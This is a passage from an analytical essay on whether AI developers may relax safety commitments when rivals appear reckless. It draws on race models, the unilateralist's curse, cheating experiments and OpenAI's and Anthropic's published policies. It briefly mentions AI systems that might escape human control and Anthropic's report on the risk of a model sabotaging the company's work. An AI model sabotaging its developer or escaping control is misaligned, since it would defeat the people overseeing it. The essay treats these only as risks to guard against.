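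### What the best reply depends on

The best reply to the AI version of the collapse objection is that developers claiming a finely drawn exception would often be wrong, usually in their own favour. If that is true, the best code has a coarse exception for very large reductions in risk, preferably with an outside judge, and no general permission to break safety rules whenever the developer calculates that this would help. Rule consequentialism then still differs from act consequentialism, though not by much. A sensible act consequentialist also allows for her own bias, so the theories disagree mainly about a developer whose case doesn't meet the code's conditions but who has unusually good evidence that it is genuine.

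This is an empirical premise, and no argument about the definition of a disaster can replace it. It is plausible, given how much money a developer can make by believing that its rival is reckless, but it could be false. Evidence about how people use exceptions available to everyone would help settle it. If developers judged these cases well, and the public kept trusting their promises despite occasional breaches, the best code would let developers break their safety rules for much smaller reductions in risk. Hooker's theory would then require almost the same acts in this field as act consequentialism does.

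## Models and experiments on an exception that every developer may use

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI developers misjudge their rivals. But we can calculate what a given error rate would lead to if every developer could use the rival exception on its own judgement. Suppose five careful developers each judge the other four, with an independent 10% chance each time of mistaking a careful rival for a reckless one. A developer gets all four rivals right with a probability of 0.9<sup>4</sup>, about 66%, so it has a 34% chance of seeing a reason to cut its safety steps. The five developers make twenty judgements between them, and the chance that all twenty are right is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, about 12%. So there is an 88% chance that at least one developer sees a reason to cut its safety steps, although none of them is reckless.

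On the conduct reading, where a rival's recklessness is enough to release a developer from its rules, that developer now cuts its safety steps. One of the five has now become reckless, so the other four can use the exception without making a mistake, and suppose they all do. With the risks from the worked example, and assuming that the five are equally likely to be first and only the first system matters, the probability of catastrophe is 5% if all five keep their steps and 10% if all five cut them. Allowing the exception raises the risk from 5% to about 9.4%.

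The own-breach reading does better, because a developer must also believe that cutting its safety steps would make a disaster less likely. If half the developers who see a reckless rival believe this, each developer has a 17% chance of cutting its steps, and there is a 61% chance that at least one of the five does. If one does, the other four have a reckless rival, but they must still ask whether cutting their own steps would help.

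These results assume that errors are independent. If all the developers read the same misleading report about a rival, they will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where they always agree about each other, there are only five separate opinions, and the chance that at least one developer sees a false reason to cut falls to 41%. Better judgement also helps, but with independent errors the chance is still 18% at a 1% error rate, and getting it below 10% requires an error rate of about one in 190.

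### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a general form of this problem. Several agents, who all care only about the common good, can each undertake an initiative that would affect the others. If each acts on her own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should, because it takes only one person who overestimates its value. AI developers are in a worse position than these altruists, since a developer that wrongly decides to cut its safety steps may profit from the mistake.

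*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. The winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer that is alone in thinking a rival reckless should wonder why the others disagree. The others may lack its evidence, or it may have misread evidence that they all share.

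A developer could correct for this by itself. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only agents who don't allow for their own fallibility, though people often think it affects all agents who act alone. Suppose that one rival in twenty is reckless, and that a developer notices recklessness 70% of the time but also wrongly suspects 10% of careful rivals. Out of 1,000 rivals, it would correctly suspect 35 of the 50 reckless ones and wrongly suspect 95 of the 950 careful ones. Only 27% of its suspicions would be right, so a developer that understood this wouldn't act on suspicion alone. But if one rival in five were reckless, 64% of its suspicions would be right. The correction therefore depends on how common the developer thinks recklessness is, which it has the same motive to exaggerate.

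Bostrom and his colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. Developers could apply it by using the exception only when several of them agree that a particular rival is reckless. The table shows the chance that a group of five developers would wrongly condemn one of its members if all five were careful, and the chance that it would catch a reckless member if it had one. Each developer again has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of noticing real recklessness.

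| Accusers needed, out of four | Chance of wrongly condemning someone | Chance of catching a reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | 99% |
| Two | 24% | 92% |
| Three | 2% | 65% |
| Four | 0.05% | 24% |

Requiring a second accuser removes most false alarms and adds few missed cases. Requiring a third is better still if false alarms do a lot of harm, as they do here, because a single one can lead everyone to cut safety. All of this assumes that the accusers are independent, which four companies that would all like to be rid of their safety rules are not.

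*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle of conformity because its own proposers concede that the historical record doesn't support it. This weakens the principle if it is meant to cover all unilateral action. Reporting a rival to a regulator is also unilateral, and a rule against it would silence people who are right when everyone else is wrong. But a developer that skips a test, unlike one that sends a warning, exposes people to danger before anyone can check its judgement.

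### Is it pointless to be careful when a rival isn't?

A count of mistakes leaves out cases where the rival really is reckless. In those cases, the developer might argue that its own care achieves nothing. Parfit answered this complaint with a rule against sacrifices that do no good. Economists' models of technology races differ on whether such care achieves anything, mostly because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

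*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) contains the model most favourable to the exception. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its version of a new technology. If any version reaches some unknown level of looseness, everybody is destroyed, so the risk depends only on the loosest version. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and a looser version has a better chance of winning.

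A player that is more careful than one of its rivals can loosen its restrictions up to the rival's level without adding risk, because the rival's version already determines the risk. Doing so also makes it more likely to win. So if players don't randomise, everyone is equally careless in any equilibrium (a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own). The player that values winning most relative to survival determines which levels of carelessness can be equilibria.

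Polborn gives a formula for the case where the risk rises in proportion to looseness. Suppose each of two players values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and a player twice as loose as its rival has eight times the rival's chance of winning. In the best equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is then 6.7%. If one player comes to value winning as much as it would lose in a catastrophe, the probability rises to 33%. The other player becomes just as loose as the first, even though its own values haven't changed.

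This explains why a careful company might give up its safety rules when it faces a reckless one, but it doesn't show that the prevent-disaster clause would let it. When the careful player copies the rival, the probability of catastrophe stays the same, so the breach prevents nothing and just improves the careful player's chance of the prize. Only Parfit's rule could apply, and only if careful testing did no good.

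Even copying the rival's safety standards is harmless only if the developer knows how loose they are. If it thinks they are looser than they are and matches its estimate, its own standards become the loosest and raise the risk for everyone. The next developer then has a looser standard to match, and may make the same mistake.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only the loosest version matters. That assumption might be right if all the companies were building almost the same system and it either was or wasn't dangerous beyond a certain point. But if each system carries its own independent risk, cutting safety steps adds to the danger even when the rival is already reckless.

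Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to use for making their systems more capable. A lab that uses more reaches a system that surpasses human scientists sooner, so it is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize for all of them. When the labs race, each uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities, the transition takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they use 0.06%, the transition takes 69 months, and the probability is 6%.

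If only one lab adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, which Gan presents as a reason not to rely on one lab's restraint. For the rival exception, though, it matters more that the probability falls by 18 points while two rivals are still racing. A lab in this position can't say that its restraint does no good, because rejoining the race would add those 18 points back.

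Safety work also remains useful during a race. Each lab starts out spending 5% of its computing power on safety. If every lab had to spend 25%, they would race harder and put all the rest into capabilities, but the risk would still fall from 75% to about 54%. Taking resources away from safety because everybody is racing anyway would presumably raise the risk.

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose the 50% share, so none of these figures is a forecast. The rivals' response is also sensitive to the size of the prize. When one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab would have anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. The case Gan worked out in detail is right at the boundary between these two responses.

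In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) model a race in which the danger depends on the safety efforts of both the winner and the loser. They find that, for plausible values, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's effort matters. One reason is that losers tend to be less capable companies, which cut more corners to catch up. The other is moral hazard. If safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others, a problem Emery, Park and Trager compare to cutting carbon emissions.

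A developer that says "my testing matters less because the danger comes mostly from them" is therefore giving the usual excuse of a free rider. Its own contribution to the danger may be smaller than its rival's. But Kahn defines a disaster by what would happen if everyone could act on that excuse, and here everyone would do less and the total danger would rise.

### More developers, more danger?

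If every developer may use the exception, the number of developers should matter. In the opening calculation, having more developers is clearly worse, because each one forms an opinion of every other. Two developers form two opinions, and the chance that at least one opinion is wrong is 19%. Five developers form twenty opinions, and ten form ninety.

Polborn's 2025 model gives the reverse result. The risk of catastrophe is highest with two players, provided that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. When a small advantage counts for a great deal in the contest, his formula gives a 42% probability of catastrophe for two players and 32% for five. His explanation is that a player who dies in a catastrophe loses as much however many others die, but with more rivals, a little extra recklessness is less likely to beat them all, so players gain less from it.

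A year later he reached the opposite conclusion with two co-authors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool, more of it goes to speed, and the risk that the system causes a catastrophe rises. The labs in Gan's model also race harder as their number grows. The risk is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four, partly because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds.

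The models give different results on how the number of competitors affects safety, so a rule consequentialist shouldn't rely on any one of them. In all of them, a single developer would be more careful than two in competition. In Polborn's model, two developers that are allowed to copy each other are enough to produce the worst result.

### Does the threat of breaking the rules keep rivals careful?

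A public exception could also deter recklessness, a benefit that the calculations so far leave out. A rival that knew others would stop being careful as soon as it did might decide to stay careful. In Polborn's model, for example, a player loosens its restrictions to get ahead of the others. If they would match it immediately, it would gain no advantage and would only increase the risk to itself.

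*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this idea. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at full speed regardless of safety, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

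The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms race, and neither can be induced to pace forever. If it is high, at least one firm would rather slow down even against a rival that always races. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria. In one numerical example, the firms always race when the danger measure is below 0.5, either outcome is possible between 0.5 and 1, and always racing is not an equilibrium above 1.

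Under certain conditions, including that the danger isn't too high, the firms can sustain pacing if each adopts a public policy of pacing as long as the other does and racing forever after any departure. This works if and only if each firm would do better when both pace than when both race. An unconditional promise to pace can be worse because, in the middle range, if the danger never gets too high, a firm could do better by racing against a rival that would pace whatever happened. The model therefore supports a kind of rival exception, in which a developer announces in advance that its restraint depends on everyone else's.

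This policy does little to help the careful developer, because it works by preventing departures from pacing and does nothing about a rival that has already departed. Racing is then only a punishment, and it leaves both firms worse off than pacing would have. A rule consequentialist can count the good that the threat does beforehand, as Hooker's version counts the good of other people's expectations. But he has to weigh that against the harm in cases where the threat fails and somebody has to carry it out.

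False alarms are also much more damaging when a single departure ends the arrangement forever. Suppose each of two firms has a 10% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has started to race. The arrangement has an 81% chance of surviving each year, and only a 43% chance of lasting four years. If the punishment lasted one year and the firms then went back to pacing, they would pace about 84% of the time. But a shorter punishment deters less, and may not keep a rival from racing.

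A developer could also threaten to speed up while still running all its safety tests, since the rival in this model holds back because it can't keep a lead. This would break fewer promises and could deter the rival just as well, unless the tests were what slowed the developer down.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues rely on commitment instead of threats. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports their finding that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should respond by slowing down. Competitors have less reason to believe a commitment if it contains an exception that the company interprets for itself. Whether a threat or a firm commitment does more to slow a rival depends on the prize, the danger and how the rival reasons, and a developer is unlikely to know all of these.

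### When the race has already started

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out is still exposed to the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter developers from deploying. Suppose an AGI system is 10% likely to cause a catastrophe no matter who deploys it. A developer bears 10% of the harm in expectation whether it deploys first or lets its rival do so, so doubling the harm doesn't change its decision. Only the prize depends on who deploys first, and each developer deploys too early in order to win it. Tan calls the conditions under which they deploy at an expected loss the "suicide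 region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

In the standing example, the harm from a catastrophe doesn't cancel out, because the careful developer's system is less dangerous than the rival's, and cutting safety steps narrows that difference. A worse catastrophe would therefore give the careful developer a stronger reason both to be first and to keep its safety steps.

Tan's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the opponent will press ahead anyway. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which describes the situation before the race begins. In that model, two players each choose whether to develop AGI safely, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that greater danger favours pacing. In their model, a firm can lower the risk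 by pausing, because its rival may pause too.

A developer that wants to use the exception will naturally say that the race is already on, but part of its evidence is its rivals' behaviour, which may be a response to the developer's own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this one of its main objections to the view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. If one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, it is a mistake to treat the opponent's choice as fixed.

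Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that when there is an advantage to being first, competition can lead firms to deploy their systems too early, but that it can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A developer may therefore also be wrong to assume that its rival will hurry.

### Knowing more about the rival

Better information could help a careful developer that often misjudges its rivals, but the first well-known model of an AI race suggested that it could also make things worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams with different capabilities competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can spend some of its capability on safety, and the team with the most left over wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of succeeding and a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

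Suppose a leading team knows that its only rival is 0.1 behind and expects it to spend nothing on safety. The leader can spend just under 0.1 on safety and still win, which leaves about a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that knew it was 0.5 ahead could be much more careful, so learning that a rival is close makes a team more careless. In *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and greater enmity between them can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

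Emery and his colleagues point out two strong assumptions behind the finding that information increases the danger, namely that the team slightly ahead always wins and that only the winner's system can cause harm. In their own model, a small lead only improves a team's odds. They find that information still increases the danger when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. When luck plays a larger part, the race is often safer if information about capabilities is public than if it is private. Companies that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and that outweighs the extra danger from the ones that learn they are close.

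Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's internal systems stay hidden until release, it can build a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may then be able to keep pacing only if the delay before release is short enough.

Learning that a rival is close in capability gives a developer a reason to hurry, but learning that the rival is running its safety tests after all removes the reason for the rival exception. So a developer that sincerely wanted to avoid false alarms would ask for evidence of the rival's tests and safeguards, and would not need its benchmark scores.

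### How people behave when they have an excuse

All these models assume that companies calculate correctly in their own interest. The experiments most relevant to the exception are about fear and excuses, and none involved AI companies.

In a 2013 study of pre-emptive strikes by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, two people sat at separate computers, each with a button. If neither pressed it before time ran out, both got the best result available. Whoever pressed first took a small loss, inflicted a much larger one on the other person, and left them unable to strike back. The only self-interested reason to press was fear that the other person would. People pressed much more often when both had a button than when the other person was unable to attack.

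This game resembles preempting the rival more than cutting safety steps, because pressing the button disarmed the other player, while skipping a test does nothing to the rival's system. Still, it shows that people will pay to harm a stranger who has done nothing wrong, out of fear of what the stranger might do.

Shalvi and three colleagues studied excuses more directly in 2011. Participants rolled a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody could catch them lying. Some people rolled three times but had to report only the first roll. An honest group would have reported a six about 17% of the time, and its average report would have been 3.5. If everyone had reported the highest of their three rolls, 42% of the reports would have been sixes and the average would have been about 5.

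The reports matched what would be expected if people chose their best roll. People who could see only one roll lied less, although they could have claimed any number just as safely. The extra rolls seem to have let participants lie while still feeling honest, and people also considered a lie less unethical when the liar had seen a better number. A developer with four rivals is in a similar position because it can look at all four and report the one that seems most reckless.

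A related finding, that people cheat more under time pressure, has held up less well. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer reported it in 2012 from two experiments with 72 people in each. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues later repeated one of these experiments with 428 people, and then again with 297, and time pressure didn't increase cheating either time. The die-rolling studies therefore give more reason to worry about developers' excuses than about their deadlines, though a developer in a hurry may still make honest mistakes.

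Some researchers have tried to get closer to the real decisions with role-playing. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as governments and AI companies over many simulated years. Its facilitators reported in 2024, after running 43 games over four years, that races destabilised the simulated world and that players often reached international agreements, which proved hard to maintain. These are the facilitators' impressions, without a comparison group, and players may have been acting out what they had already read about AI races.

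Companies differ from students in a laboratory in ways that could push the results in either direction. A company's lawyers know that a false statement about safety may come up in court, and the company will meet the same rivals and regulators again next year. The die-rollers faced no such consequences, but they also stood to gain only a few coins, and no colleague told them that choosing the higher number would save millions of lives. A company can also lose the employees who object to a decision and keep the ones who agree with it.

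A die-rolling study also couldn't provide the 10% error rate in the five-developer example. Estimating that rate would require records of what developers privately believed about their rivals' safety, and later inspections of those rivals to check whether the beliefs were correct.

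## Developers' written exceptions and their conduct in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety rules that take their competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI kept its requirements and added a provision for relaxing them. Anthropic withdrew its central requirement and replaced it with promises that depend on how its competitors behave.

### OpenAI's provision for a less careful rival

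OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company will handle the most dangerous abilities its models might develop, which concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Harm on that scale is surely a disaster when weighed against most promises, though it falls far short of extinction.

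A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, and it will "halt further development" until it has worked out what they should be.

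In the provision about rivals, OpenAI writes that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision the day after the framework appeared.

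This is a different kind of exception from Hooker's clause, although it looks like a carefully limited version of it. Hooker lets people break a rule because doing so prevents a disaster, whereas OpenAI would let itself relax a rule because doing so adds little harm. None of its conditions requires that the adjustment reduce the risk or that OpenAI try anything else first. The reasoning is closer to Parfit's rule against sacrifices that do no good, since strict safeguards on a second model may not achieve much if a competitor already offers the same dangerous ability.

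How much OpenAI's safeguards achieve when a rival's are weaker depends on the danger. Suppose 1,000 people ask the rival's model to help them plan an attack, and it helps half of them. The other 500 then try OpenAI's model. If its safeguards let through 1% of them, 5 more people get help, for a total of 505. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they let through 40%, they are still more protective than the rival's, but 200 more people get help, for a total of 700. This assumes that failing with one model doesn't make a person more likely to fail with the other. If the 500 failed because they were too inept to get past any safeguard, relaxing OpenAI's would help hardly anyone. So OpenAI would have to know why attackers fail before it could say that an adjustment was harmless.

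The argument is much weaker for a system that might escape human control, because a rival's dangerous system doesn't make OpenAI's any less dangerous.

OpenAI's provision is stricter than the rival exception in one way. It requires the rival to have released a system, so a suspicion that the rival skipped its tests is not enough. Other people can examine a released system, so false accusations should be rarer. But the provision wouldn't help the careful developer in the standing example, which wants to act before its rival finishes.

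The floor on safeguards is less reassuring, because it is relative. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with slightly more than none. If two developers each had this provision and each thought the other's safeguards were weaker, at least one would be wrong, and every reduction by one would lower the level that the other had to beat. The condition about overall risk should stop them from sliding very far, but it excludes only meaningful increases, and a developer could make many small increases, none of which seemed meaningful by itself.

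OpenAI would also be its own judge. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

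### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe this as a commitment to pause. It applied regardless of what other developers did.

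In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), justifies the change by arguing that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a Time interview quoted by PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

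This argument for staying at the frontier works only if being first matters a great deal or the company makes its rivals more careful.

Even if the argument is right, Hooker's clause could not have released Anthropic from its pledge in February. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", although it looks likely enough to prepare for. So the company did not yet face a disaster that it could prevent only by breaking its pledge.

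Anthropic would reply that it didn't break the promise but withdrew it publicly, before it became hard to keep, and that it had always described the policy as a living document. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the company some credit for this. He thinks Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, but that admitting this openly is better than breaking them silently or changing the policy just before a release.

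That seems right but incomplete. People who relied on the pledge, such as employees who joined because of it, now know they can't depend on it. But a pledge to hold back dangerous models matters most when competitors are pressing ahead. If a company can withdraw the pledge as soon as it sees that situation coming, nobody can rely on it for its main purpose. Anthropic could have written the condition about competitors into the policy in 2023, and people would then have relied on the pledge less. Anthropic can also change the current version without advance notice, since it promises only to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect.

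Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise changes what the rule about keeping promises requires of it, but not what the rules against endangering strangers require. If training a model without adequate safeguards would expose people to serious danger, doing so is as wrong after February 2026 as it was before, unless the prevent-disaster clause permits it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. These include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may bypass the filters, and protection against theft of its models. It will also publish safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.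 Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. Anthropic thinks that, at each level of danger, a developer should make a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

An appendix covers Anthropic's competitors. The commitments there that could delay Anthropic's work concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or which double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it has such a model, or will soon have one, and that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety, it will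 match their precautions, delaying until it can.

If a reckless rival is close behind, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, however careful the other competitors are. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and it can't have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful when one of them is reckless. Even without a reckless rival, such evidence may be hard to get. If there were four relevant competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four would be about 41%.

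This reverses the burden of proof in Hooker's clause, under which someone who isn't sure that breaking a rule is necessary to prevent a disaster has to keep the rule. Anthropic's promise doesn't bind it if it isn't sure that its competitors are careful, so a careful competitor that keeps its safety work secret has the same effect as a reckless one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and hopes that companies will make their precautions easier for others to see.

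In the appendix, though, Anthropic only declines to promise a delay and doesn't give itself permission to do anything dangerous. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and according to its policy page, it edited the text in April to make its freedom to pause clearer (Anthropic, 2026). It will also make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguards if they cost it no more than they cost the competitor, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

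The policy is stricter about arguments that use competitors as a justification. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, and what benefits it expects. It must also describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's leaders also need the agreement of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold Anthropic to its mission.

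Outside reviewers have a smaller role. Anthropic must use at least one when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their criticisms. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, which may be after the board has decided, and they can't forbid anything. They have much less power than the outside judge that might keep a rival exception narrow.

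### How the written rules compare with Hooker's clause

| | OpenAI's provision | Anthropic's policy | Hooker's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival must do | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Be close in capability without showing strong safety | Nothing in particular |
| Who judges the rival | OpenAI | Anthropic, with board and trust approval if the comparison is a major reason to proceed | The agent, on the evidence available |
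| Must other means have failed? | No | No, but Anthropic must describe its efforts to get regulation | Yes |
| Is it public? | Yes, OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment | Yes, with some redactions | Not in each case, though many think the code itself must be |
| What floor remains | Safeguards more protective than the rival's, without meaningfully more risk overall | Existing safeguards at least, and freedom to pause | Every other rule, unless breaking it would prevent the disaster |

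The companies do better than Hooker's clause on publicity because both have to explain themselves, which lets other people look for mistakes. Under Hooker's clause, a person who breaks a promise to save a life needn't announce it.

The written exceptions do much worse on necessity. Anthropic comes closer to meeting it than OpenAI because it must report what it did to encourage regulation. But a company could report a single unanswered letter to a senator and still proceed, which would fall far short of what Hooker's clause requires.

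Hooker's clause also normally requires the breach it permits, but neither company claims that it would ever have a duty to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust them. This is another sign that these provisions protect a company from a competitive disadvantage, which is a reasonable aim but not the purpose of the prevent-disaster clause.

In its 2018 charter, by contrast, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project, which leaves it free to keep competing with a reckless one. Like Anthropic's commitments, this promise lapses if OpenAI doubts that the rival is careful, and a company that would rather keep competing has a motive to doubt it.

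### Can a developer tell that it is the careful one?

In the worked example, the result depended on the size of the gap between the careful developer's risk and its rival's. OpenAI and Anthropic each admit that they know little about their rivals' risk. In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Yet under the 2025 provision, OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival's safeguards were weaker. It could test the public version of the rival's model, but it couldn't see how the rival monitors misuse or protects the model from theft.

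A developer should know itself much better than it knows its rivals, but even this knowledge has gaps. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. A careful company should do this when its tests become inconclusive, but its estimate of its own risk is then partly a matter of judgement by people who want to release the model.

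Anthropic's security is another example. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, by Mathur, reports that by November 2026 the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this was representative of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. The company deserves credit for looking, but it already regarded itself as a responsible developer while it had those weaknesses, and it can't have included them in its estimate of its own risk before it found them. A rival that has found only 100 such weaknesses may be more secure or may just have searched less.

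In a much smaller case from 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly because rushed tests were worse. This is probably all true, and Anthropic volunteered the information. But Anthropic itself judged its breach harmless and then loosened the rule, and a much less careful company could do the same.

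Outside evaluators could help. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the access employees have, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommended similar steps. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access employees have, because they have trade secrets to protect and such access is expensive and annoying to provide. He also doubts that written risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them.

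Evaluators inside one company also can't say whether it is more careful than another. They could usefully tell the public that Anthropic ran the tests it promised. To say that its system carries a 5% risk and a rival's 20%, they would need similar access to the rival and a common way to measure both. OpenAI's essay proposes a common measure of capability. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a developer must prove that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI says it will publish its own perplexity figures over time. Even if every company did this, the figures would measure only how capable the systems were, while a rival exception depends on how dangerous they are.

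So the careful developer can show others that it has taken particular precautions, but it can't show by itself that it is the careful one. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects contested judgements whenever a government can block a dangerous model, because the science of measuring risk is poor. He still prefers giving governments that power to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities accurately.

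### Had the developers run out of other options?

A developer may appeal to the prevent-disaster clause only if no permissible act would prevent the disaster. Both companies' conduct in late 2026 suggests that they still had permissible things to try.

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic then delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei could extend the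 delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial. He writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. Amodei also says that no safety incident prompted the delay.

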